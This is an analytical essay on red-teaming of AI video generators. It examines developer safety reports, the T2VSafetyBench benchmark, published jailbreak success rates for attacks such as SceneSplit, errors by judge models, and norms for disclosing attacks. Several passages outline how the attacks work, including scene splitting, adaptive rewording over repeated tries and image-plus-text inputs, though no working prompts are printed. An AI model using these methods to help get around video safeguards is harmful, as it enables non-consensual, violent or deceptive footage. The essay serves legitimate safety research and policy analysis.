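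The same is true of Google's tests for dangerous capabilities, which covered cybersecurity, self-replication and help with weapons. Google found little risk, partly because Veo 3 was poor at writing legible text and tended to produce cinematic footage with frequent cuts, which made realistic coercive videos difficult to produce. Google's engineers were trying to remove these limits, and Google now advertises text in videos as a feature of Gemini Omni. A safety finding that depends on what a model can't do has to be tested again with each new model. For Veo 3.1 Lite, a later version, Google DeepMind (2026) referred readers to the Veo 3 card for its approach to safety testing and added that it had seen no "safety regression" from Veo 3.1.

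Runway has published less about its red teaming but has been more candid about one failure, glimpses of nudity in its tests of live video. McDowell explained in September 2026 that the classifier checking the stream comes from another company, Zentropi. The classifier has 25.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but uses only 3.8 billion of them on any one input, so it is nearly as fast as a much smaller model.

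At 24 frames per second, up to 12 frames pass during an average check, and some checks take longer. The full check before download can't undo what a user has already seen. Runway therefore planned to concentrate its manual testing on borderline requests, the ones most likely to pass the input filter. McDowell doesn't report how many requests Runway tried or how many led to a glimpse, so readers learn what kind of failure to expect but not how common it is.

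Three companies are a small part of the market. The Chinese companies ByteDance, Kuaishou and MiniMax also offer video generators, as does Elon Musk's xAI, which launched Grok Imagine 1.0 in February 2026 (eWeek, *xAI Launches Grok Imagine 1.0 Video Generator Amid Ongoing Safety Controversies*, 2026). OpenAI's blocking rates can't be used to estimate those of these products, which have different models, filters and rules.

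### What red teaming can establish

Even a fuller account would be hard to judge, because companies mean different things by red teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises that their organisers had described publicly. None of them concerned video. One took place at DEF CON, a hacker convention, and the others tested language models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The paper also surveyed the academic literature and analysed public comments to NIST, the US standards agency.

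Across six red-teaming exercises, there was little agreement about what red teaming is for, who should do it, what version of a product to test or what to do with the results. The choice of testers affected the results. Crowdworkers with limited time tended to try attacks that easily produced harmful output, which could leave harder attacks untested. Subject experts usually had more time and explored risks in more depth. Only three of the exercises led to public examples of harmful behaviour, and only one led to the release of its full set of 38,961 attacks.

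Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red teaming as the answer to every regulatory worry "verges on security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them. They accepted that companies may use red teaming well in private, but objected that public descriptions of it commit anyone to very little. This objection fits the May 2026 card for Gemini Omni Flash closely, but it fits the first Sora card less well, since that card names testers, gives dates and describes some of what changed.

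To improve these exercises, they drew up a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after each one. Answers to several of them would help a reader of the Sora 2 card: what counted as success, how much time and computing power the testers had, what instructions they received, and who was responsible for each fix.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that the question about instructions matters. The researchers first reviewed 228 pieces of earlier work, 38 with human testers and 190 with automated ones, and identified 13 ways in which instructions differed, such as length, whether they gave examples and whether they defined harm.

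The researchers then ran an experiment in which only the instructions changed. They took five real sets of instructions from industry and academic organisations and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers tried every attack on five open-weight models. A judge model scored the resulting 22,500 attempts.

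Instructions that named the harm very broadly or very precisely led to more successful attacks than those in between. Short and long instructions had higher success rates than medium-length ones. Instructions with examples also had higher success rates, while those that defined harm explicitly had lower ones. The researchers found the same patterns when they used one of the most capable models available as both attacker and target.

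The result about detail is stronger because the researchers deliberately varied detail while keeping everything else fixed. The five original texts differed in length, examples and definitions, but also in other ways, so it's harder to tell which of these affected the results. The testers were AI agents following instructions written for people, and human testers might react differently. The study also didn't test video generators. Still, if changing the wording of the instructions can change the success rate when the attacker and target stay the same, a low number of failures in a developer's report could come from good filters or from instructions that led testers away from the model's weaknesses. Feffer and colleagues argue that organisers should publish their instructions for this reason.

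Developers have a better reason for withholding the test requests themselves. A request that got past the filters is a working jailbreak until the developer fixes the weakness, and it may still work on a rival's product after that. But a company could let outside researchers run the requests under agreed conditions, or share them with researchers who apply, as Miao and colleagues do with their benchmark. Without such an arrangement, readers have to trust the developer's word that the requests were difficult.

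Developers also disclose little about failures that remained at launch. Google wrote of Veo 3 that "specific issues were mitigated prior to launch", which leaves open how many others it found and did not fix. OpenAI warned that some harmful behaviour might still get past Sora 2's safeguards, but it didn't say which kinds its testers had produced after the last round of fixes.

Few people would expect a company to practise full disclosure on its own model by describing unrepaired weaknesses in detail. But it could safely publish aggregate figures on how many weaknesses testers reported, how many it repaired, how long the repairs took and how many repairs withstood a second attack. These figures would give misusers almost no help. The case for publishing attacks depends on repair times, which none of the accounts from OpenAI, Google and Runway described here includes.

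## Experiments on deployed video generators

Outside researchers measure the safety of finished products by sending them harmful requests and counting the harmful videos that come back. They have reported attack success rates for products whose developers have published none, such as Google's Veo. They also agree that filters which judge wording or single frames can miss harm that lies in a sequence. The success rates are harder to interpret because each depends on which requests the researchers sent, how often they tried and what they counted as harmful.

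### The common test set

The attack papers discussed below all take their requests from T2VSafetyBench, a 2024 benchmark by Miao and colleagues that contains 5,151 requests covering 14 kinds of harm. Of these, 2,841 come from four existing collections, including 1,787 that real users wrote for video generators. GPT-4 wrote another 1,558, which the researchers screened by hand. Attack methods designed for image generators produced the remaining 752.

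The real users' requests came from a collection of 1.67 million. The researchers kept only those that a toxicity classifier rated above 0.8, then reviewed them. Success rates on the benchmark therefore apply to requests chosen for being harmful and do not measure how often ordinary use produces harmful video.

Miao and colleagues tested nine models on a subset of 689 requests, making one video per request with each model. GPT-4o judged sampled frames, and at least three of 60 volunteers watched each video in full. The share of videos GPT-4o judged harmful ranged from 22.3% for Open-Sora-Plan to 58.0% for Open-Sora. Both are open-weight models with no filter for sexual content. Open-Sora-Plan had the lowest rate largely because it generated video poorly and often failed to draw a recognisable celebrity or logo. A low rate can therefore mean a good filter or a weak model, and the researchers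 expected rates to rise as models improved.

Results for a single product also varied widely by type of request, which the averages don't show. Runway's Gen-3 produced no pornography in the test, but GPT-4o judged its video harmful for every request involving a public figure.

The judge model was least reliable on harm that emerges when a viewer connects successive elements, such as captions, which is where video differs most from still images. Its correlation with the volunteers' ratings was only 0.627 for this kind of harm, compared with 0.896 for public figures. Even when the correlation is fairly high, the judge's estimate of how many videos are harmful can be far from the volunteers'. For copyright the correlation was 0.717, yet GPT-4o judged 85.7% of the videos from Kling, a Chinese product, to be infringing, while the volunteers judged only 38.1% to be.

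GPT-4o rated each video from 0 to 100, and its instructions defined 60 as a video that "partially meets the definition of unsafe video but may contain ambiguities". At least two later attack papers count any score of 60 or more as a success, so their successes include some borderline videos.

### Videos that start from an image

T2VSafetyBench consists only of text, but many products also accept a starting image. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) covers this case with 392 pairs of an image and a text request, spanning 10 kinds of harm. The researchers looked for images that were harmless by themselves, and in most of their published examples the text is harmless by itself too.

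GPT-4o gave each video an unsafety score, and a separate model measured quality, mainly by how well the video matched the request.

| Model | Type | Average unsafety | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX | open-weight | 44.5 | 66.8 |
| Open-Sora-Plan | open-weight | 33.6 | 63.2 |
| I2VGen-XL | open-weight | 31.0 | 50.1 |
| Kling 1.0 | commercial | 24.7 | 59.8 |
| Runway Gen-3 Turbo | commercial | 17.1 | 46.9 |

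These are average scores, so 44.5 does not mean that 44.5% of the videos were harmful, and the scores are not comparable to attack success rates. The commercial products scored as safer, and their filters rejected some of the inputs. But Gen-3 Turbo had the lowest quality score and struggled even with an innocent request for a woman dancing, so some of its apparent safety came from not following instructions. Both commercial products are early versions that their makers have since replaced, so the results are weak evidence about what the companies sell now.

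Ma and colleagues also tried two existing attack methods on the three open-weight models, for two kinds of harm. The unsafety score fell in ten of the twelve comparisons. For self-harm, a text filter caught 35% of the original requests but only 9% or 13% of the altered ones. However, the models had trouble understanding the altered requests. *VMDT* (2025), a broader test of video models, also got more harmful video from plain requests than from reworded ones, and attributed the difference to weak models rather than better safety. An attack has to get past the filter in words the model still understands, and finding such words should get easier as models improve.

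### Headline rates and the attempt budget

Lee, Park and colleagues tested an attack called SceneSplit on five commercial products in *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* (2025). They used 220 requests, 20 from each of 11 categories, and allowed up to 15 tries per request. Peng, Jiang and colleagues tested a different attack on four products in *Between Safe Boundaries* (July 2026), using 700 requests, 50 from each of 14 categories. *The Price of Consistency* (September 2026) used 280 requests and an attack that supplies an image as well as text.

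The table compares each paper's own attack with plain requests, meaning the benchmark's requests sent unchanged. (A few of these may already be disguised, since attack methods produced about 15% of the benchmark.)

| Paper | Product | Plain requests | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Sora 2 | 30.5% | 68.6% |
| Lee and colleagues | Veo 2 | 33.1% | 78.2% |
| Peng and colleagues | Sora 2 | 32.7% | 60.4% |
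| Peng and colleagues | Veo 3.1 | 39.2% | 69.6% |
| *The Price of Consistency* | Sora 2 | 41.4% | 62.1% |
| *The Price of Consistency* | Hailuo 2.3 | 42.9% | 75.4% |
| *The Price of Consistency* | Grok Imagine | 47.5% | 77.5% |

SceneSplit's 68.6% on Sora 2 means that for 68.6% of the requests, at least one of up to 15 tries produced a video that the judge called harmful. It does not mean that 68.6% of tries worked. If every try had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

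1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 79%.

An attack that fails nine times out of ten could therefore have a headline rate of 79%.

Lee and colleagues published enough detail to show the effect of repeated tries on Veo 2. SceneSplit succeeded for 42.7% of requests with one try, 60.9% within five, 73.6% within ten and 78.2% within fifteen. Independent tries with a 42.7% chance each would have succeeded for about 94% of requests within five, so the tries were clearly not independent. Some requests worked almost at once and others kept failing.

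Attacks also succeeded more often when the tester learned from earlier tries. When the researchers generated five new versions of each request without using earlier results, the rate within five tries was 46.4%, less than four points above the one-try rate. When each new version took account of what had happened to the last one, the rate was 60.9%, about 18 points above the one-try rate.

The attempt budget also distorts the comparison with plain requests. With one try per request on each side, SceneSplit's advantage on Veo 2 is 9.6 percentage points, or about 21 of the 220 requests. The advantage looks like 45 points when SceneSplit's 78.2%, which took multiple tries, is compared with the 33.1% for plain requests, which got one try each. The fairest baseline would be a person who retries and rewords requests by hand, because that is what a misuser without the paper would do. None of these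 papers measured that baseline, so none measured how much its attack would help a misuser.

Lee and colleagues made one comparison with equal limits. They adapted RPG-RT, an attack on image generators, and allowed it 15 modifications per request. It reached 61.8% on Veo 2, about 16 points below SceneSplit. It reached only 34.1% on Sora 2, but it was at a disadvantage there because the researchers had tuned it only on Veo 2.

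An attack with a lower success rate can be more practical if it needs fewer videos. The attack by Peng and colleagues needed an average of 2.46 videos per request on Veo 3.1, while SceneSplit needed 5.54 attempts on Veo 2. Someone who pays for each video might well prefer the attack by Peng and colleagues, even though its success rate is lower, at 69.6%. The attack in *The Price of Consistency* chooses its input before sending anything to the product and apparently uses one video per request, so its 20.7-point advantage over plain requests on Sora 2 is closer to a like-for-like result, although the attack used an image and the plain requests did not.

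*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity, with the same sort of harmful goals, definition of success and conditions, and if the judge measures that success accurately. In its example from medicine, more patients survive two years on a new treatment than survive three years on the old one, which doesn't show that the new treatment is better. The attacks it discusses are jailbreaks of language models, but video experiments violate these conditions just as easily.

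### What happens when others rerun an attack

Two of the 2026 papers reran SceneSplit on Sora 2 as a comparison for their own attacks. Peng and colleagues reported a success rate of 52.3% and *The Price of Consistency* reported 58.2%, compared with 68.6% in the original experiment. These lower rates alone are not enough to conclude that Sora 2 had become safer or that the first result was exaggerated.

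Much of the drop arises because the reruns tested more categories. Both included all 14, but Lee and colleagues left out three: public figures, copyright and harm from connected elements. They acknowledged that SceneSplit does badly on public figures and copyright, since it tends to lose the details that make a person or character recognisable. The next table averages the published category results over the 11 categories that all three papers share.

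| Paper | Judge model | Plain requests | SceneSplit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o | 30.5% | 68.6% | 38.1 points |
| Peng and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.3% | 61.1% | 23.8 points |
| *The Price of Consistency* | Qwen3-VL-30B | 43.2% | 59.1% | 15.9 points |

Compared on the same categories, the July rerun is 7.5 points below the original instead of 16.3. Chance alone could just about produce a 7.5-point gap with samples of 220 and 550 requests. SceneSplit's advantage over plain requests shrinks much more, from 38 points to 16, partly because plain requests did better in both reruns.

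Chance cannot explain all the discrepancies. On Kling 1.0, Lee and colleagues reported 78.6% and the July rerun gives 65.6% over the same 11 categories, a gap nearly four times the standard error. The gap is even larger on LTX-Video, an open-weight model without a safety filter. SceneSplit scored 82.3% on it in the original paper and 50.0% in *The Price of Consistency*, again over the shared categories. Since LTX-Video has no filter that a company could have tightened, the difference must come from the model version, its settings, the number of tries, the judge or the way the researchers rebuilt the attack.

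On Sora 2, SceneSplit succeeded on 10% of copyright requests according to Peng and colleagues and on 75% according to *The Price of Consistency*. Plain copyright requests succeeded 10% of the time in the first paper and 55% in the second. The two judge models probably differed in what they counted as showing a protected logo or character, since it is hard to believe that the same product behaved so differently in this one category.

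The lowest success rate reported for SceneSplit comes from *TempQ-Jail* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared seven attacks in September 2026. SceneSplit succeeded on 18.3% of requests within five tries and 35.7% within ten, compared with 47.1% within ten for the July attack.

This experiment differed from the others in almost every respect. The researchers ran CogVideoX-5B, an open-weight model, on their own computers, with an input filter based on GPT-4o-mini and no output filter. Their clips had 17 frames and lasted about two seconds, which leaves little time for a sequence of events. They used 70 requests in six categories, and kept only requests for which every attack could supply at least ten versions. They also fixed each attack's list of tries in advance, so SceneSplit could not adapt to earlier results. Adapting had produced most of its gain over five tries on Veo 2.

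Fang and colleagues recorded why each try failed in more detail than the other papers did. In 83.7% of SceneSplit's tries, the request passed the filter but the model made a harmless video. The low score mostly reflects how CogVideoX-5B handled the requests. It is not evidence that Sora 2's filters had improved or that CogVideoX-5B is safer than Sora 2. Under a stricter standard that also required the harm to persist over time, SceneSplit's success rate within ten tries fell to 24.3%.

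The ranking of attacks changes between experiments. DACA, an older attack on image generators, scored 16.7% on Sora 2 in the July paper, about half the rate for plain requests. In the September comparison, it scored 72.9% within ten tries and beat both SceneSplit and the July attack. In the July test, the researchers passed DACA's finished requests to the video products, so DACA probably had far fewer tries.

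All four attack papers report that their own new method performs best on average. This could happen without any dishonesty, because researchers spend months tuning their own attack and perhaps a few days getting someone else's to run. It is still a reason to trust an independent rerun more than the original result, and to trust a test by researchers with no attack to promote more than a rerun by researchers promoting a rival attack.

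### Errors by the judge

A judge that receives only sampled frames and no audio can miss harmful content, so an attack's true success rate could be higher than the published one.

False alarms push the other way, and repeated tries multiply them. Suppose a judge wrongly calls 3% of harmless videos harmful. In a test with one try, this adds at most three points to the success rate. If an attack makes 15 harmless videos for a request and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

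1 − 0.97¹⁵ ≈ 37%.

The problem is worst when the same judge decides when to stop the attack and whether it succeeded, as in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. Each attacked request then gets up to 15 chances to trigger a false alarm, while a plain request gets only one, so false alarms also exaggerate the attack's advantage. The 3% is hypothetical, and the paper does not report the judge's actual false-alarm rate. Peng and colleagues reduced this risk by using other models to guide the attack and GPT-5 only for the final judgment.

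*The Price of Consistency* reports that its judge, GPT-4o and human annotators arrived at similar average rates for its own attack on the three commercial products. This agreement supports the averages, but it is weaker evidence that individual videos were judged correctly, because false alarms in one category can cancel out missed harm in another.

Some "successful attacks" are videos that no filter was meant to stop, because these judges apply the benchmark's definitions of harm rather than the company's rules. T2VSafetyBench counts grotesque images and horror as "disturbing content", which a company may allow film-makers to create. One of the benchmark's examples of trademark infringement is a woman running in branded shoes.

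This may help explain why OpenAI's own figures differ from those of the outside tests. OpenAI reported that Sora 2's safeguards blocked 95.1% of harmful violent content, but plain requests for violence succeeded 30%, 34% and 60% of the time in the three outside tests. OpenAI judged its filters by its own rules and on its own requests. The outside rates also vary by a factor of two, and two of the three tests used only 20 violent requests, so each video in those tests changes the rate by five percentage points. Neither set of figures can be used to correct the other unless both are based on the same requests and definitions.

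### Products that change and harms nobody may test

A company can change a commercial video generator's blocklist or threshold without announcing it or renaming the product. An outside tester sees only that a request that worked on Monday fails on Friday. The three papers that tested Sora 2 name the product but give no dates for the tests. If OpenAI changed the filters between the experiments, nobody outside the company can separate the effect of that change from the effects of different judges and requests.

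Researchers could reduce the problem of product updates during an experiment by recording the date of every request and sending a fixed set of plain requests at the start and end. A change in the results for the fixed set would suggest that the product had changed. They could also run the old and new attacks on the same days, in random order, so that an update would affect both.

The experiments omit some harms for legal and ethical reasons. No published success rate covers child sexual abuse material, because a successful test would create it. The rate for adult pornography is a poor substitute, because companies may use separate and stricter checks for content involving children, as OpenAI has done.

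Sexual videos of private individuals present a similar difficulty. T2VSafetyBench has categories for pornography and for public figures, but none for sexual videos of ordinary people made without their consent. A realistic test would need somebody's photograph, and a successful one would harm that person unless they had consented. A test with consent would not reproduce the abuse, but it could still show whether the product requests any evidence of permission. The attack papers therefore provide the least evidence about two of the harms that matter most to the dispute over publishing.

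### From success rates to real misuse

The case that these products are weak doesn't depend on the exact percentages. Separate research groups obtained videos that their judges called harmful from every commercial product they tested, often with plain requests. Even if half of the successes reported on Sora 2 were false alarms or videos that OpenAI allowed, the new attacks would still have worked on about 30% of requests. A few clear examples are enough to show that a filter can fail, but showing that one product is safer or one attack is better than another requires matched conditions, which these papers mostly lack.

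The rates are much less informative about the amount of harm. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on a pass-or-fail rate. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. T2VSafetyBench's averages also ignore severity.

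A benchmark rate also leaves out how often people ask for each kind of harm. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests of each kind that a model fails to refuse by that kind's share of real requests. In their example, the language model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful ones in a benchmark. Self-harm requests made up 0.05% of requests in a collection of real conversations, and hateful ones made up 0.14%. The model would therefore be expected to fail to refuse about 1 self-harm request and 7 hateful ones per 100,000 requests, even though its two refusal rates are similar. A developer could do this calculation for video from its own logs, but outsiders don't know how often users make each kind of request.

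The experiments provide some evidence about uplift, though none was designed to measure it. *The Price of Consistency* also tested five open-weight models with plain requests. Two of these, LTX-Video and Open-Sora, have identical results in all 14 categories, which looks like a copying error. The other three produced harmful video for 57.6% (Wan), 67.7% (CogVideoX) and 57.4% (VideoCrafter) of requests. The paper's new attack reached 62.1% on Sora 2. By this measure, someone trying to make harmful video could do about as well with a free model and no attack.

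But the judge checks whether the frames show something harmful, not whether a viewer would take the video for real footage, so these success rates don't show how much more a convincing video would help an attacker. This omission may hardly matter for crude gore or pornography, but it could matter a great deal for a fake news clip or an imitation of a real person.

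## What attack papers say about publishing

Researchers who attack video generators have not measured how much their methods help people misuse these models. Instead, some defend publication in an ethics statement, a short passage about the risks of the work that usually appears near the end of the paper. A good statement also records whether the researchers told the developers about the attacks and what they withheld from publication.

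### What the video papers report

Most of these researchers attacked products the public can use. *T2V-OptJail* (2025) reports attacks on Pika, Luma and Kling, and *Two Frames Matter* (2026) reports attacks on Kling, Hailuo, Pixverse and Seedance. Lee and colleagues, Peng and colleagues and *The Price of Consistency* also report attacks on commercial products. Fang and colleagues attacked only an open-weight model on their own computers.

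Notice matters most for hosted products, which a company can repair for every user at once. The table compares three of the papers.

| Paper | First public | Live products tested? | Discusses misuse? | Notice to developers | Material withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | None reported | Images blurred, but example attack requests printed in full |
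| Peng and colleagues | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | None reported | Ethics section mentions none |
| Fang and colleagues | September 2026 | No | Yes | Planned, but not yet given at submission | Attack requests and video frames |

"None reported" doesn't mean that the researchers told nobody. They may have emailed a company and left it out of the paper.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method could help people make misinformation or violent videos, but answer that the weakness "already exists within the models" and that developers need to know about it to build better filters. Peng and colleagues make the same points ten months later, in places with nearly the same wording. Both statements begin with a "positive societal impact", then acknowledge misuse, then reply that the weakness was already there. Authors in the same position may well use the same defence, but readers learn very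 little about the risks of a particular attack from a statement that would fit almost any jailbreak paper.

Fang and colleagues say they attacked no commercial service, took their harmful requests from an existing benchmark, kept the videos in restricted local storage and were the only people who watched them. They also say they had not yet contacted the developers of CogVideoX, the model they attacked, but would do so before the work is published. That promise appears in a preprint that is already public, so unless they contacted the developers between submitting the paper and posting it, the method became public before the developers were warned.

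The three papers also differ in how well their withholding guards against misuse. Blurring an image spares the reader an unpleasant sight but doesn't stop someone from making a similar one. A request that has worked is much more useful to a misuser than an image, because it can be copied or adapted. Lee and colleagues blurred the images but printed the requests behind them and instructions they had used to automate the attack. Fang and colleagues held back both requests and images, though their preprint explains the method, so a capable programmer could produce new requests.

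### How often attack papers report notice

*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* reviews 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on attacks on language software and defences against them. None reported coordinated disclosure, and 41 did not discuss ethics at all. Some of the others stated that their work carried no risk. This is the most direct count of disclosure in AI attack research, though it does not cover video.

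Zero out of 80 may make the field look worse than it is. Many of the papers attacked models that the researchers had trained themselves, so there was no company to tell. Others attacked old models such as Google's BERT, and some only proposed defences. A fairer figure would count only papers that broke commercial products, but the survey doesn't give one. It does note that papers on newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, also didn't report whether the researchers had notified anyone. The survey left out preprints, where its authors fear the situation is worse.

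Disclosure is much more common in computer security. *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research* (Koch, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) sampled 23 security papers published since 2018 and found that 16 reported disclosure. The sample included only papers that actively searched for vulnerabilities, so nearly all of the researchers would have had something to disclose. The other seven papers didn't mention disclosure, even though it is the accepted practice in the field.

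Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, reviewed all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024. They found that ethics reporting was uneven. Authors who discussed ethics concentrated on matters such as disclosure and ethics board approval, and seldom weighed the harms of the research against its benefits. By contrast, the video papers by Lee and colleagues and by Peng and colleagues both weigh harms against benefits, at least in general terms, but neither reports a disclosure.

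AI researchers have practical reasons for giving notice less often. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* points out that removing a weakness from a model may require expensive retraining, and that nobody may be maintaining an open-weight model any more. Researchers are also under pressure to test many models, and each one may mean another company to contact personally. Many companies have no official channel for reporting jailbreaks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

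Some recent papers on other kinds of models show that a useful disclosure statement is possible anyway. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the dates and channels of its reports. Its authors wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, and received no meaningful feedback. They then emailed individual safety researchers there, one of whom answered and agreed to pass the report on. *PAST2HARM* (2026), on image generators, names three developers that its authors notified before submission.

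*ADVERSA* (2026), by contrast, states that its author notified no vendor. It explains that the jailbreaks, which worked on language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, relied on general tactics already described in the literature. The author still withheld the exact requests, because they could help people misuse the models without adding much to the research, but offered them to researchers who ask. This reasoning is open to dispute, since a company might want to know that an old tactic still works on its newest model. But readers can at least assess it, which they can't do when a paper doesn't explain its decision about notifying vendors.

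### The rules authors work under

*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) recommends a conference rule that authors who find a vulnerability in a deployed system should normally tell the vendor early enough for it to be repaired before publication. The submission should describe the steps they have taken to disclose it, or their plan and timetable for doing so. If they think disclosure would be inappropriate or harmful, they should explain why and say what else they are doing to reduce harm.

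*ADVERSA* does fairly well by this standard because it gives a reason for not notifying anyone. Fang and colleagues give a plan but no timetable. The ethics statements by Lee and colleagues and by Peng and colleagues contain neither a plan nor a reason.

Conference rules on disclosure vary. Koch and colleagues read the calls for papers of ten security and privacy conferences from 2018 to 2026. They classify the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy as requiring disclosure of security vulnerabilities throughout that period, and its call has had a separate passage on disclosure since 2021. But of the eight calls they could examine for 2026, four did not mention disclosure.

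The USENIX Security Symposium, another leading conference, required authors for 2026 to analyse how their work affected each group with a stake in it, or to justify another approach. For 2027, an ethics appendix is "no longer mandatory", according to USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), though the organisers strongly encourage one. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every submission and can reject a paper on ethical grounds.

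USENIX requires an appendix on open science. Authors must share the code and data behind their results or explain why they can't. USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason for not making them public, but asks authors to share the material confidentially with reviewers if they can. This partly solves a problem with withholding, since someone outside the research team can check the attack without the material becoming public. Later researchers still can't repeat the work unless the authors agree to share it.

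The conference timetable also leaves time for a private warning. Authors who submitted by the first deadline, 25 August 2026, have until 14 January 2027 to deliver the final version, and USENIX publishes the papers after that. Those 142 days are well over the 90 that software companies commonly get. Authors can also ask USENIX to hold a paper back until the symposium opens on 11 August 2027, almost a year after submission. A researcher could therefore report a weakness on the day of submission without delaying publication. However, USENIX permits preprints, and posting one in the meantime would make the attack public sooner.

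However, security conferences don't control most research on video jailbreaks. The reference list in Fang and colleagues places Lee and colleagues at ICLR and *T2V-OptJail* at NeurIPS, both major machine learning conferences, and lists *Two Frames Matter* and the work of Peng and colleagues only as preprints. ICLR accepted a paper that attacked five commercial products and whose ethics statement doesn't report notifying any of the five companies. Its reviewers may have asked about this in private, but they evidently didn't require the published paper to address it. Preprints don't go through a conference's ethics review before they become public, so in practice the researchers decide whether to publish.

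### Testing the case for publishing

The usual justification for publishing can be set out in four steps:

1. The weakness already exists.
2. Other people would find it anyway.
3. Developers and researchers act on what they read.
4. Publishing therefore lowers harm.

The papers rarely spell out all four, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Their experiments support the first step well. Even if the judge models' success rates are too high, the researchers got harmful videos from products with filters. But a weakness does no harm until a misuser knows about it. Under the theory of disclosure, whether to publish depends on how many misusers already have the attack, and neither Lee and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues cite a case of anyone misusing their attacks before publication.

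There is some indirect evidence for the second step. *Two Frames Matter* appeared in March 2026 and the paper by Peng and colleagues in July, and the two attacks rest on closely related ideas. The July paper doesn't cite the March one and presents the weakness as new. If the two groups worked independently, they found much the same thing within months of each other, and a third group could have done so too. However, both groups study jailbreaks and had budgets for commercial video and language models, so their results are little evidence of whether someone who wants to humiliate a former partner would have found the attack.

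The second step is also hard to reconcile with the need to show that an attack is new to get it published. The newer an attack is, the less likely it is that misusers already had it. Lee and colleagues describe theirs as exploiting a "novel and previously unaddressed type of vulnerability".

Fang and colleagues argue that their paper gives misusers only "marginal uplift" because every technique they combined was already public. Their results lend this some support. Within ten tries, the combined attack beat the best earlier one by 2.6 percentage points, or about two requests out of 70. But this comparison assumes a misuser who has already found the earlier attack and got it working. A paper that collects and ranks scattered techniques could help a newcomer much more.

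The argument that similar attacks are already public also gets easier to make with each new publication. Every paper after the first on a given kind of attack can use it, and each one adds to the attacks that the next can cite. Shevlane and Dafoe advise asking what rule the whole field should follow, and that advice applies here. If everyone compares their attack only with what is already published, the field could end up releasing a complete set of attacks in small steps, none of which looked important by itself.

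The third step combines two claims, one about researchers and one about developers. Researchers do use published attacks. Peng and colleagues reran the attack by Lee and colleagues to compare it with their own, and so did Fang and colleagues. This work also has some connection with defence, since Tianmeng Fang, Jiayang Liu and Xiaochun Cao worked on both the Fang attack paper and T2VShield, the defence discussed earlier. But a published defence protects people only once a developer builds it into a product.

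There is much less evidence that developers respond. Lee and colleagues and Peng and colleagues say they hope their work will lead to better filters, but their ethics statements name no company that changed a product because of a published attack. When Peng and colleagues reran the older attack, it still worked for more than half of the requests on each of four commercial products. Their paper came out ten months after the original, though they don't date their tests, so the interval may have been shorter. A company may also have made a partial repair that doesn't show in these figures. Even so, the results make it seem unlikely that developers read the first paper and promptly fixed the problem.

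*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' disclosure policies, found that the policies began to cover AI weaknesses later than academic papers did. The policies also lagged behind real incidents, so the companies could have been learning from the research or reacting to the incidents.

*XOXO* (2025), which describes an attack on AI coding assistants, contains the clearest report of a repair. The researchers told GitHub about a weakness in its Copilot assistant before publication, tried the attack again later and concluded that the company had probably fixed it. This is evidence that a developer can act on a private report, but it doesn't show that publication was necessary.

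The conclusion in the fourth step follows from the other three only if publication speeds up or improves repairs enough to outweigh the new misuse it causes. None of the three ethics statements in the table estimates either effect. *PAST2HARM* states that its authors "judge" the benefit to be greater than the risk. That may be an honest opinion from people who know the attack well, but their careers benefit from publication.

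### What a written method adds

Opponents of publication can accept that the weakness already existed and still object, because exploiting it takes skill and time, and a written, automated method supplies the skill and saves the time. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on Veo 2, the finished system took an average of 323 seconds per request. It generated each new wording and judged each result unattended, which a person would otherwise have to do by hand. The attack worked about equally well when the researchers ran it with a different language model, so it doesn't depend on one supplier's tool.

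Researchers compete to improve the same qualities a misuser would want. A paper is stronger if its attack succeeds more often and needs fewer paid videos per success, and Peng and colleagues present their low number of video queries as one of their attack's main advantages. Even a years-old weakness can become much cheaper to exploit once someone publishes an efficient attack.

How much misuse follows publication depends on who can use the method. Peng and colleagues assume an attacker with enough expertise and resources to run a separate language model that writes and refines requests. Someone that capable might have built an attack without their paper, while someone much less capable may be unable to rebuild one from a description. Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" covers people between these two levels of skill. Publishing ready-made requests widens the zone, as publishing code does,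 so whether a paper prints them matters more than whether it blurs its pictures.

*XOXO* argues that nobody can design an effective defence without knowing how an attack works, and it includes advice on defences alongside its attack. This is a good reason to give defenders the details, but it doesn't show that everyone else needs them. *PAST2HARM* offers its full data only to vetted researchers who sign an agreement, and Miao and colleagues screen access to their benchmark's requests in a similar way. Vetting takes time, though, and may shut out students or small companies without a well-known name behind them.

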